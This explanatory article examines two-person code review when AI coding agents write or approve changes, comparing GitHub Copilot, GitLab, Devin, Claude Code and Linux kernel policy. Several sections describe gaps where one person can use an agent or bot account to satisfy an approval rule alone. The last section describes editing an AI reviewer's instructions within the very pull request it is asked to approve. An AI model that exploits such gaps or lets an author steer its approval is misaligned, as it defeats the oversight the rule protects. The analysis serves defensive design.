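# AI Coding Agents as Authors and Approvers under Two-Person Review Rules

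## What is a two-person review rule for, and what changes when one party is an AI?

A two-person review rule keeps a code change out of a software project until at least two people, usually its author and one approver, have agreed to it. The second party is whoever must agree besides the author. This is often a single colleague. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google and found a median of one reviewer per change. Since 2024, coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code changes on their own once someone gives them a task, have become authors in many projects. In 2026, some companies and platforms began to let an AI system's approval satisfy the rule. Whether the rule still works when an AI is the author, the approver or both depends on what people originally wanted it to do.

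### One change, from branch to production

An engineer at an online shop wants to fix how the checkout page rounds prices. The shop keeps its source code in a repository, which stores files with their full history. Git manages the repository, and a platform such as GitHub or GitLab hosts it. The code that customers use comes from one line of that history, the main branch. The engineer starts a separate branch, edits the files there and saves the edit as a commit. Every commit names an author, who wrote the edit, and a committer, who recorded it. These are usually the same person, but they can differ, such as when a maintainer applies a patch someone else emailed. Git takes both names from settings on the user's machine without verifying them.

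To get her edit into the main branch, the engineer uploads ("pushes") her branch to the platform and opens a pull request, a change proposed for review (GitLab calls it a merge request). This gives the platform another record of who is responsible, the account that opened the pull request, and this record requires a login. Automated tests run. A colleague, the approver, opens the diff, a line-by-line display of what would change, leaves comments, waits for a revision and approves. Merging then brings the change into the main branch.

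The engineer has to wait for her colleague only if a setting called a required approval is on, which blocks merging until a set number of eligible accounts have approved. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators choose the number and can require approvals from accounts with write permission or from a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the code. The engineer cannot supply the approval herself, because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests (*Approving a pull request with required reviews*).

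An approval is meaningful only for the text the approver saw. Administrators can therefore have GitHub cancel existing approvals whenever the diff changes, or they can let old approvals stand and require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest push. GitHub recommends cancellation to anyone worried about "hijacked" pull requests, in which somebody adds unapproved content after the approval. Both settings are optional, and administrators can bypass these restrictions by default.

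After code is merged into the main branch, automated systems build it into a runnable program, test it and deploy it to production, the machines that serve real users. These systems typically log in through service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, points out that a rule about merging does little if an employee can skip the main branch and deploy directly. It recommends that production machines require proof of each automated step. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes such a check on Borg, the system that runs the company's services. By default, Borg starts a job only if its code comes from a designated place in the company's repository, where most changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An engineer can override the check in an emergency but must give a reason, and the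 system then logs the code and alerts the security team.

### Two keys and two clerks

The principle behind two-person review appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. It argues that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one because different holders can keep the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Its examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. The keyholders can be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so a program may hold a key, but the holders must be distinct so that whatever corrupts one does not affect the other.

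David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), took their version of the rule from bookkeeping and called it separation of duty. A company divides a purchase into steps, such as placing the order, recording the delivery and authorising the payment, and gives the steps to different employees, so that no clerk alone can pay a friend's firm for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson conceded that the method fails when employees collude, and suggested assigning people to tasks at random to make collusion harder.

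Auditors and software companies now use the term separation of duties for the principle that no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive action. GitLab's *docs* trace the company's ban on its own engineers merging code by themselves to a 2022 change in support of "segregation of duties", another name for the same principle. The rule's two sources have different implications once software can approve a change. On Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, a program qualifies as a keyholder if it really is separate from the author. Clark and Wilson, however, were writing about employees, whom a company can question, discipline or dismiss.

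### Four purposes

Security engineers value the rule because it stops one person from making a harmful change alone. Spradlin and colleagues class code review as a form of multi-party authorization, in which no one can submit a change without someone else. The rule is meant to guard against a malicious employee, a careless one, and an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. An attacker has to disguise a backdoor well enough to get it past a reviewer, which takes effort and risks discovery. The protection fails when two insiders conspire or an attacker takes over several accounts, and it is weak when the reviewer approves a change without understanding it.

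In April 2025, the maintainers of SLSA, a standard for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, judged two-party review to be the strongest control against many of the threats to source code, but also called it controversial. They proposed it as the highest level of their source code requirements because projects with a single maintainer have great difficulty meeting it. SLSA's *Source* requires both parties to be human.

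Most programmers would probably name a different purpose first, catching mistakes. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by hand and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for review, but only a small share of the sampled comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned minor, low-level logic errors. Similarly, in a survey that Sadowski and colleagues ran at Google, all 44 respondents found code review valuable overall, but only two reported that the comments on their latest change had revealed a bug.

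Such counts understate how much review reduces mistakes, because some of the effect comes before the reviewer reads the change. Google observes in an account of its review practice that authors take more care over a change when they know a colleague will see it, and finish tests they might otherwise have put off. An AI reviewer can clearly help catch mistakes, but it is less clear whether authors tidy up as carefully for a machine as for a colleague.

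Review also leaves a record of who is accountable for each change. An engineer who finds a strange line of code years later can look up the change that introduced it, see who wrote and approved it, and read their discussion. Companies also need this record for investigators and auditors. Google keeps the source behind its protected services for at least 18 months, and has automated many of the checks it once did by hand to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. An AI reviewer can produce a fuller written record than a hurried colleague would. But the record is partly meant to show who is accountable for the decision, and a service account cannot be held accountable. That has to be a person, such as the engineer who asked for the change or the administrator who gave the software its power to approve.

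The fourth purpose, spreading knowledge of the code, was close to the original one at Google. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced code review there, whose main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Review would also ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code, so that knowledge stayed in the company when someone left. Finding bugs was a secondary aim. Bacchelli and Bird likewise found that reviews at Microsoft spread knowledge and improved team awareness as well as producing fixes.

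An AI approver is the poorest substitute for a human when the purpose of review is to spread knowledge of the code. If an engineer writes a change and an AI approves it, only one person in the company knows the code, and if an agent wrote it too, perhaps nobody does. A model can usefully explain the code later to anyone who asks, but the team still lacks a second person who has already thought about the change and might object to the next one.

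### Accounts in place of people

A code hosting platform can check which account opened a pull request, which account approved it, whether the approving account has permission and whether the two accounts differ, but it cannot identify the people behind them. Saltzer and Schroeder called what a computer recognises a "principal" and described it as the unit of accountability. They knew that principals and people do not always match, and called a principal that several individuals share a "protection group".

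For decades, the mismatch between accounts and people did little harm to code review. Nearly every account belonged to one person, so two accounts usually meant two people. The exceptions, such as a stolen password or a second account under a false name, were security failures that a company would try to prevent.

Software also had accounts, but it did narrow jobs. The changes from 2014 to 2016 that Sadowski and colleagues studied could include some written by robots, provided a human had reviewed them. A few bots could approve changes. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a bot called Rubber Stamper lets certain harmless files, clean reverts and clean copies of existing changes skip code review. It never gives the separate approval required from a code owner. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that if a bot supplied both approvals,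 anyone able to create a revert could merge it without involving another person.

A coding agent is different because a person can direct its account, in ordinary language, to write almost anything. In the rounding error example, the engineer could instead be the requester and ask an agent to fix the error. The agent opens a pull request from its own service account, and she approves it. A platform that only compares accounts lets the change through because the author and approver have different accounts. But only one person has taken part, and she could just as easily have asked for a backdoor. GitHub prevents this for its own agent, Copilot, by refusing approval from the person who assigned it the task.

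AI reviewers are AI systems that examine a proposed change and comment on it or approve it. With agents and AI reviewers, there are four possible arrangements of author and approver.

| Author | Approver | Humans who must agree to the finished change |
|---|---|---|
| Human | AI reviewer | One, the author |
| Coding agent | The requester | One, the requester |
| Coding agent | Another human | One, the approver; two if the requester has also read and accepted it |
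| Coding agent | AI reviewer | None |

When a human writes a change and an AI reviewer approves it, the rule's ability to stop a harmful change depends entirely on the software. The author must be unable to alter the reviewer's instructions or manipulate it with text in the change itself, because either would let her control the approval of her own work.

A requester who approves her agent's work did not write the code, so she can read it with some of a reviewer's distance and may well catch the agent's mistakes. But nobody is in a position to catch her own mistakes, including any in what she asked for.

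Having another human review the agent's change comes closest to the old rule. A colleague who did not give the agent its task can refuse the change, and learns something about the code by reading it. The weakness is now on the author's side. If the requester passes the agent's work along unread, the colleague is the first human to look at it, and no one on the author's side can explain from experience why the code is the way it is.

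When an agent writes a change and an AI reviewer approves it, one person's request can lead to a change in production that no human has read. If the organisation runs the agent on a timer, nobody needs to make a new request. The value of the second review depends largely on how separate the two systems are. Two copies of one model may miss the same error without colluding, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted distinct keyholders to prevent this kind of shared failure.

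The platform's records do not always show which arrangement applies. If an engineer has an agent write the whole change on her laptop and then pushes it from her own account, the pull request will look as if she wrote the change herself.

### How agents entered the process

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer able to work through a task on its own. That October GitHub previewed Copilot code review, which could comment on a pull request but not approve it. In February 2025 Anthropic previewed Claude Code, an agent that runs in a developer's own terminal and can make commits under the developer's name. In May 2025 OpenAI launched its Codex agent, and GitHub introduced a Copilot agent that developers can assign tasks to and that opens the resulting pull requests from its own account. These products mostly automated writing code and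 left approval to people. In September 2026 GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required approvals.

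## Who is the author when an agent writes the change and a human accepts it?

When a coding agent writes a change, a platform can record either the agent or the requester as the author, and this choice affects who may approve the change. If the agent's account is the author, the requester can approve it, so one human can satisfy a rule meant to require two.

### Counting the humans

Suppose Alice's company requires one approval on each pull request. She asks an agent to change how the company's online shop calculates refunds. Her colleague Bob also has permission to approve changes. The table shows the minimum number of humans needed to merge the agent's change, leaving aside approvals from AI accounts.

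| Set-up | Recorded author of the pull request | Can Alice give the required approval? | Fewest humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with an ordinary bot account | The bot | Yes | One: Alice |
| GitHub Copilot, at Alice's request | Copilot | No | Two: Alice and Bob |
| GitLab agent, at Alice's request | Alice | No, by default | Two: Alice and Bob |
| GitHub Copilot, on a schedule Alice set up | Alice | No | Two: Alice and Bob |
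| GitLab agent, on a schedule Alice set up | A service account | Yes, if she is an eligible approver | One: Alice |

Two humans does not mean two readers, since neither platform checks that Alice has looked at what the agent produced.

The weakness of ordinary bot accounts is older than coding agents. A security engineer at the online marketplace Mercari, iso, described how an attacker could use GitHub's own automation service to open a pull request, then approve it herself.

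### GitHub leaves the requester out of the count

Under GitHub's exception for Copilot, the agent remains the author and the requester's approval does not count toward the required number. GitHub has changed how it words this rule. During the 2025 preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told users that if a repository required approvals, they could not approve a pull request they had started by assigning an issue (a written description of a bug or task) to Copilot. A later version, written after the product became "Copilot cloud agent" in 2026, told requesters that they could approve the pull request but that their approval would not count. This version also applied to anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request, whether or not they assigned an issue.

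GitHub's current page, *Review output from Copilot*, is shorter and less clear than the earlier wording. It says that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count" and that another reviewer must approve. The surrounding text suggests that "your" refers to the requester, since it addresses someone whose review Copilot has requested after finishing a task. But on its own, the sentence could apply to anybody.

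One advantage of letting Alice approve without counting her approval, rather than blocking her, is that she can record that she read and accepted the finished change. Bob then knows that he is not the first human to look at it. But GitHub does not require her to leave this record.

In other parts of the platform, GitHub has been moving the requester closer to authorship. Copilot is the author of each commit it makes and the human who assigned the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Since March 2026, each commit has also linked to the logs of the agent's session, so a reviewer can find out why Copilot made an edit. In June, GitHub announced in *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) that a search for Alice's pull requests would also return those Copilot had opened for her. On the same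 day, it announced in *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) that release notes would credit such work to the requester "with" Copilot instead of to Copilot alone. Despite these changes, the pull request itself still belongs to Copilot.

Scheduled work needed a different solution because nobody makes a request when the agent starts. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives the example of an automation that looks for failing tests every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. GitHub attributes an automation's code and pull requests to the user who created the automation, and does not let that user approve those pull requests. Alice may therefore be recorded as the author of a change she has never seen. This is a strange description of who wrote the code, but it stops her from being the change's second party.

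### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab makes the requester the author of the merge request even when a person starts the agent by hand. Its original proposal, *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, would have made the agent's service account the author, with a link to the human for auditing. When GitLab (2025) announced composite identity that January, it described how agents had made it difficult to determine who authored code, commits and merge requests.

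GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for the company's developers, explains that the human must now be the author because she could otherwise bypass GitLab's default ban on self-approval.

When Alice starts an agent, GitLab issues a token, a credential that software presents in place of a password. The token belongs to the agent's service account but also contains Alice's user number. The number is in the token's scopes, the part that normally lists what the holder may do.

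When the agent uses the token to request a file, issue or project, GitLab refuses unless both Alice and the service account have access to it. Alice therefore cannot use the agent to reach something she could not open herself. The agent also gets the more restrictive of the two roles. Even if Alice is a Maintainer, with broad powers over the project, the agent works as a Developer because that is the service account's role.

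GitLab then records Alice as the author of the merge request. In each commit that the agent pushes directly with Git, the service account is the author, because it generated the code, and Alice is the committer. A reader can therefore tell from the commit history that an agent wrote the lines and from the merge request which human must not approve them.

Naming Alice as committer also matters for approval in GitLab, where a project can choose to bar anyone who committed to a merge request from approving it. GitLab identifies these people by the committer's email address. This is less reliable for commits made through GitLab's web pages or API, because GitLab may replace the committer with its own identity when it signs them. GitLab then uses the author's email address instead, which would not identify Alice if the author field named the agent.

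GitLab keeps a log of actions on the platform for auditors. Since version 19.3, an entry for an agent's action names the service account "on behalf of" Alice and stores her name, username and number separately. Other records are less complete. GitLab's user documentation, *Composite identity*, warns that the log of requests made with these tokens does not cover Git operations such as copying a repository, and that GitLab deletes agents' session records after a retention period.

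Composite identity does not cover scheduled automations, which run with no human user. They use a dedicated service account, whose role is the only limit on what they can do. The service account is both author and committer of the commits. GitLab therefore has no requester to name as the author of the merge request, and its rule against self-approval does not apply to the person who wrote the schedule. Alice could set up a nightly agent, give it instructions and approve its output. GitHub's approach of naming the automation's creator would close this gap. In 2025 GitLab was considering whether to link fully autonomous agents to other identities.

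An ordinary service account on GitLab has the same problem. Service accounts are available on all GitLab plans, but composite identity requires one of the two paid tiers. An administrator also has to turn it on for an account with a command, because the normal settings page does not offer it. If a team connects its own agent to GitLab without turning on composite identity, the agent is a plain bot.

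### Is prompting the same as writing?

GitLab defends its choice of author by claiming that, from a compliance perspective, prompting an AI to write code is "equivalent to writing the code yourself". It regards the service account as a proxy for the human's intent. It adds that compliance frameworks typically forbid one user from both writing a change and approving it for production.

The claim is convincing when the rule's purpose is to stop one dishonest employee. Alice chooses the task, words the request, and can ask again until the agent gives her the code she wants. An agent might refuse to write an obvious backdoor, but she could ask for it in innocent-looking pieces or add the last piece by hand. She has at least as much control over the code as if she had typed it herself, so her approval adds no protection against her.

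Mistakes are a harder case. If the agent's change doesn't handle a customer returning half an order, Alice may notice this as readily as she would in a colleague's work. In that respect she is reviewing someone else's change, so one could argue that her approval should count. Her review would also be a real check if an attacker had manipulated the agent, since the harmful intent would not be hers.

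This argument leaves out mistakes in the request. Suppose Alice asks the agent to refund an item's current price, but the shop owes customers the price they paid. The agent writes the code, and Alice reads it, sees that it matches her request and approves it. Bob, who doesn't share her misunderstanding, is more likely to ask why customers should lose money if an item goes on sale after they buy it.

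Alice's approval is also weak evidence that she checked anything. A platform records the same approval whether a requester studied every line or clicked straight away, and requesters vary in how closely they read what agents write. If the platform names her as the author, she has to wait for Bob's review. Counting her as the reviewer instead would avoid that wait, but it would remove Bob, the only person who had no part in setting the task.

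GitLab's equivalence is therefore a sound basis for deciding who may not approve a change, but it doesn't reliably show what the author knows about that change. Alice can answer a reviewer's questions only if she has studied the agent's work.

Programmers disagree about what makes someone an author. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a 2026 thread on the Python developers' forum, one participant argued that an agent is a tool and that the author should be the person who can be held responsible for the code. Another wondered whether contributors who let an agent make commits understand what is going in under their name. A third said that generated code felt like his own only after he had worked through the logic and written it out himself, even if he ended up with the same text. Alice becomes the author as soon as she submits the change if authorship depends on responsibility, but if it depends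 on understanding, she must also understand the code.

### When humans and agents both write part of the change

Many changes include both human-written and agent-written code. Alice might write the tests by hand and leave the rest to the agent, or Bob might correct a few lines while reviewing. The ban on self-approval applies to the account that opened the pull request, regardless of who wrote which lines.

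On GitHub, a reviewer who wants to change a Copilot pull request can push commits to its branch or mention Copilot in a comment and ask for the edit. If Bob adds ten lines himself and then approves the pull request, he is approving his own code, even though he is neither the pull request's author nor the person who requested it. An optional GitHub rule would stop him by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push.

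That rule helps less if Bob asks Copilot to write the ten lines, because Copilot then makes the last push. GitHub's longer 2026 wording excludes the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, but Bob only asked Copilot to edit it. If GitHub applies this wording literally, Bob's approval counts, and the requester-approval gap reopens for those ten lines because nobody else has to agree to them.

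GitLab's optional committer setting matters in a similar case. Bob writes a change and opens a merge request. Alice starts an agent that adds a commit to it. Bob is the author of the merge request, so the ban on self-approval does not affect Alice, who is only the committer of the agent's part. She can approve the whole merge request unless the project has chosen to exclude committers from approving.

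A stricter rule would bar everyone who wrote, pushed or prompted any part of a change from approving it. In a team of three, that could easily leave nobody to approve the change.

### Claude Code, Codex and Devin

With other companies' agents, the gap depends on which account opens the pull request. An agent that runs on Alice's computer generally works under her name. Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal version of Codex, makes commits with the user's Git identity by default. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (2026), a post on Christian Tietze's blog, explains how to change the settings so that Codex appears as the author. In *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, on OpenAI's forum, a user compiling a dataset of agents' commits reported that those from Codex carried no apparent mark of the agent, while Claude's often had a line naming Claude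 as co-author, and those by Devin and Copilot were recognisable from the author's name or email address.

If Alice also opens the pull request from her own account, the platform requires Bob's approval, though he may not realise that an agent wrote the code.

Anthropic's Claude Code can also run somewhere other than the developer's computer. The web version puts an Anthropic email address in the commit's author line unless the user changes it, according to a participant in the Python thread. Another version runs inside GitHub's automation service, where a developer can ask for a change by mentioning Claude in a comment. By default, this version checks that the requester has write permission for the repository and is not a bot, but these checks don't restrict who can approve the result. Claude then works through the Claude GitHub App, which has permission to push code and create pull requests.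 If the app opens the pull request under its own identity, GitHub's ban on self-approval applies to the app and doesn't stop the requester from approving.

Cognition's Devin lets an administrator choose whether it always opens pull requests under its own name or opens them as the user. Under the "User" setting, Devin still opens the pull request as itself if the user has not linked a GitHub account to Devin. A user could therefore unlink their account, ask for a change and then approve it. With the stricter "User only" setting, Devin fails to open the pull request when a person has no linked account, but automations still fall back to Devin's name.

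Administrators can also let Devin open a pull request as anyone who contributed to the session. Alice could start the session and give nearly all the instructions, Bob could add one, and the pull request could appear under Bob's name. Alice would then be eligible to approve a change that is mostly hers.

Devin has separate settings for commits, which allow several combinations of human and agent as author and committer. A company's security practices can call for different committers. GitHub verifies a commit's cryptographic signature against the committer's email address, so a company that signs all of Devin's commits with one shared key has to make Devin the committer. On GitLab, the human should be the committer so that GitLab can keep her from approving the change.

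Since Git does not verify either field, a rule about approvals is safer when it relies on the account that someone logged in to.

The Python thread began because the Python project defined authorship more strictly than GitHub did. A contributor had used Copilot to fix a bug in Python, whose contributors must sign a licence agreement. The project's bot found Copilot in the commits' author line and blocked the change because Copilot had not signed the agreement. The contributor got past the check by rewriting the commits. A participant who had examined the bot considered this the right solution for the time being, but thought the project could improve the bot to recognise the human directing the agent.

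### Who signs off in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has long had its own way of linking each change to a person. Contributors send patches by email, and maintainers decide whether to accept them. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it meets the licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug may write and commit a fix but must never send anything itself.

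This policy treats the requester as both author and reviewer, which settles the argument over which she is. Alice has to read the agent's code critically as part of her duty as the person submitting it. The maintainer's decision is in addition to her review.

In October 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had Claude Code write the implementation and tests for a performance improvement and review the code under his direction, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). He ran the speed tests himself and submitted a series of ten patches. Other reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which operations run. It had remained despite the AI's review and Torvalds's very experienced direction.

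The kernel developers have been less sure how to record the AI's part. Earlier in 2026 they introduced an "Assisted-by" tag, which had to name the agent and the version of its model. By July some of them wanted to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM" to avoid advertising AI companies' products. Corbet (2026), who circulated the patch to shorten it, noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying contributors' patches. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement because not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that separate kernel guidance still asked contributors to disclose their use of AI tools.

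The maintainers decided to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on October 8. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers were believed to be using AI far more often. Some contributors did not know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it. The current policy on AI assistants no longer has an attribution section.

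Slashdot's headline overstates the decision. The separate guidance on generated content was to stay, and the human was to remain responsible for the patch. According to a report by the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) rather than in the description stored with the code. LPAR, a personal blog, objects that developers who later find a serious defect will have no easy way to tell whether an AI wrote the faulty code. They will have less information, but the tag was not a reliable guide either, because most users of AI left it out.

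## Can an AI's approval satisfy the rule on today's platforms?

On GitHub, an AI reviewer's approval can satisfy the rule if an administrator allows it. GitHub introduced this for Copilot in September 2026 and still labels it a preview. GitLab has proposed something similar for its own AI reviewer, Duo. GitLab also lets administrators exempt chosen software accounts from needing approval.

### How software gained the power to approve

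Software could approve changes on GitHub long before Copilot could. GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, runs a team's scripts in response to events in a repository, such as a new pull request. A script can submit an approving review without examining anything, so an engineer could write a change, have Actions approve it and merge it without involving a colleague. In 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets an organisation's administrators stop these approvals from counting toward the required number. To avoid breaking existing automation, GitHub let the approvals count by default, so the setting protected only organisations whose administrators changed it.

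Copilot's reviewer started with less power than these scripts. A GitHub review can be a comment, an approval or a request for changes, and GitHub used to tell users that Copilot always left a comment, which did not count toward required approvals. *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) presented the product as a way to hand off basic reviews and start improving code while waiting for a human. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents advised customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them. Usage grew tenfold after the April 2025 release, and Copilot came to account for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

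### What the September 2026 preview allows

Every Copilot review now includes an advisory assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. If administrators allow it, Copilot can also formally approve the pull request, which GitHub says satisfies the required-approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". Copilot approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels.

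| Level | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise, which can contain several organisations | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn approvals on or off for all repositories, turn them on for specific ones, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn approvals on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

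With the file path setting, Alice's company could let Copilot approve changes to the shop's help pages and leave the refund code to people. On a small team, though, the repository administrator may be one of the engineers whose changes Copilot would approve. The preview also covers GitHub's individual plans, so a project's only maintainer, who previously had nobody to approve her changes, can now get a required approval from Copilot. That still doesn't meet SLSA's requirement for two humans.

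If anyone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, and the author can ask for another review. GitHub compares this to how it treats human approvals, but cancelling those is an optional setting. GitHub mentions no such option for Copilot, so new commits may cancel Copilot's approval in cases where a human's would stand.

Copilot does not review some types of file, including logs, SVG images and package lists such as package.json, which name the outside packages a program uses. Adding one line to a package list can bring in a large amount of code written by strangers. GitHub's overview of the feature does not cover pull requests that combine one of these files with code Copilot has read. A cautious administrator would keep package lists out of the paths Copilot may approve.

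The same overview still tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. If a repository requires only one approval and Copilot's counts, the platform does not enforce that advice. Requiring two approvals would enforce it, provided no other software can give the second.

### Can Copilot approve its own agent's changes?

GitHub has not stated whether Copilot's approval counts on a change that Copilot's own coding agent wrote.

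Copilot can review such a change. In August 2026, GitHub extended full automatic reviews to pull requests opened by its agent, which had previously received a more limited review. That announcement does not mention approvals, which Copilot could not yet give. GitHub has since documented that when Copilot reviews its agent's work, it bills the human co-author, or the organisation if it cannot bill the co-author. But neither the September announcement nor GitHub's guides to using the reviewer contain a rule about approving that work.

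An AI reviewer's approval may count. GitHub gives the reviewer its own bot account and treats its approval like a teammate's. If the coding agent opens pull requests from a different account, the usual ban on self-approval would not stop the reviewer from approving them.

The main reason to doubt that Copilot's approval can satisfy the rule is that GitHub excludes the requester and requires another reviewer. Excluding the requester would lose much of its purpose if Copilot could be that reviewer, but GitHub does not specify that the reviewer must be human.

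Suppose Copilot's approval does count and Alice's company requires one approval. Alice asks for a new refund calculation, Copilot's agent writes it, Copilot's reviewer approves it, and Alice merges it. The change no longer needs a review from her colleague Bob, which the exclusion was supposed to ensure. An administrator could test whether the approval counts in a repository that contains nothing of value, but GitHub may change how the preview behaves.

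Even an explicit ban on Copilot approving its own pull requests could miss those from scheduled automations, because GitHub records the automation's creator as the author. To catch these, GitHub would have to check which software wrote the code.

### Different accounts, same judgement

A team can also build an AI approver without Copilot by connecting a program to a dedicated account that has permission to approve. When someone opens a pull request, the program sends the diff to a model with instructions about which changes are acceptable. If the model returns a favourable verdict, the program submits a formal approval from the account. GitHub treats this as an approval from an eligible account, whether the program consulted a capable model or approves everything it receives. The team itself has to decide which files the program may approve and who may edit the program.

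Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and coding agents, offers an automation that can approve pull requests. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reported setting it up to approve low-risk pull requests and assign reviewers to riskier ones. The automation could not approve pull requests created by other Cursor automations, such as minor documentation updates, which the user had hoped to stop approving by hand. Cursor replied that all its automations ran under one account, so GitHub's ban on self-approval applied.

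The block had a sensible effect, because a human had to approve a change that Cursor's software had both written and judged. But GitHub had established only that both automations used the same account. This did not show whether they used the same model, followed the same instructions or were likely to make the same mistakes. GitHub would also have blocked two unrelated models that shared an account. Two accounts can also belong to one model or one person. GitLab's *Merge requests*, a feature request, points out that the platform cannot determine whether the code's author controls a bot's access token.

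Copilot's reviewer has the opposite mismatch, with several judgements behind one account. According to a GitHub post from November 30, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), each Copilot review now combines the findings of several AI reviewers. The most thorough setting, Max, uses eight reviewers running three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because each model has its own blind spots. GitHub would still count their combined verdict as one approval. A team might reasonably trust those eight reviewers more than two accounts running the same model, but a rule that only counts approvals cannot take this into account.

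### GitLab's proposal and its exemptions

GitLab's proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let Duo approve merge requests or formally request changes. It opens with a draft release note that is easy to mistake for news of a finished feature because it uses the words "can now" to describe what Duo does. GitLab now tracks the proposal as an epic, its term for a larger body of planned work.

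Organisations would choose whether Duo's approval counts toward the required approvals, is required in addition to human ones, or is advisory. A general setting would determine whether Duo counts under rules that accept any approver, and administrators could also name Duo in specific rules. For regulated environments, GitLab recommends keeping Duo advisory and requiring human reviews.

Requiring Duo's approval in addition to Bob's would make a bad change harder to merge, but accepting the same review in place of Bob's would remove the only human who did not write or request the change.

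The proposal would also let Duo block a merge. At the time, developers could mark Duo's comments as resolved and merge without fixing anything. If Duo could formally request changes, the merge would have to wait until Duo had checked the fixes, even where its approval did not count toward the required number. Since Duo will sometimes be wrong, users with suitable permissions could override its objections, and GitLab would record each override.

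GitLab's existing exemptions remove the second party without replacing it. On GitLab's top tier, administrators can write policies that impose approval requirements on many projects at once. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, a policy can also name accounts and tokens that may bypass it. GitLab added the exemptions for service accounts and tokens in version 18.2.

The exemptions exist because approval policies were blocking routine automation, according to GitLab's *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies*. For example, a script that updates version numbers could not push its commits to a protected branch. *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* also mentions copying repositories, generating lists of changes for a release, and emergencies in which waiting for approval would prolong an outage. GitLab logs every bypass for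 auditors.

Nobody reviews an exempt account's change before it takes effect. The risk is modest when the account runs a script that only increases a version number, because anyone who has reviewed the script knows what it will produce. A coding agent's output is far less predictable. GitLab grants the exemption to an account or token and describes limits by project and branch, not by the content of the change. If an administrator exempts an account that an agent uses, the agent could change the refund calculation as freely as the version number.

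The exemptions have not always worked as intended. In a bug report, GitLab describes an exempt service account that could push straight to a protected branch but still needed approval when it opened a merge request, where colleagues would have had a chance to see the change. This held up a customer's use of Renovate, a tool that updates third-party packages.

### Who controls the reviewer?

If Alice can decide what an AI reviewer will approve, its approval adds little protection against her. Copilot takes some of its instructions from files in the repository. These files can include a security checklist to apply, for example, or an explanation of which unusual patterns in the code are intentional.

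A pull request proposes merging changes from a head branch into a base branch, usually the main branch. Until July 2026, Copilot read its instructions from the base branch. Alice could propose new instructions, but they took effect only after someone merged them, which normally meant that a colleague had agreed if the repository required approvals. That month, GitHub (2026) switched to the head branch so that developers could test new instructions before merging them. This was fairly harmless while Copilot could only comment.

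GitHub kept the head-branch rule when it introduced approvals. Its current guides describe both and make no exception for reviews that can approve a pull request. As documented, this lets Alice edit the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that she wants Copilot to approve. Copilot might disregard an instruction to overlook a problem, and GitHub has not explained how much such instructions can affect its verdict. But they give one person some influence over her own approver, which SLSA's definition of a trusted robot is meant to exclude. Her edit would appear in the diff, but no colleague has to read it if Copilot's is the only approval the repository requires.

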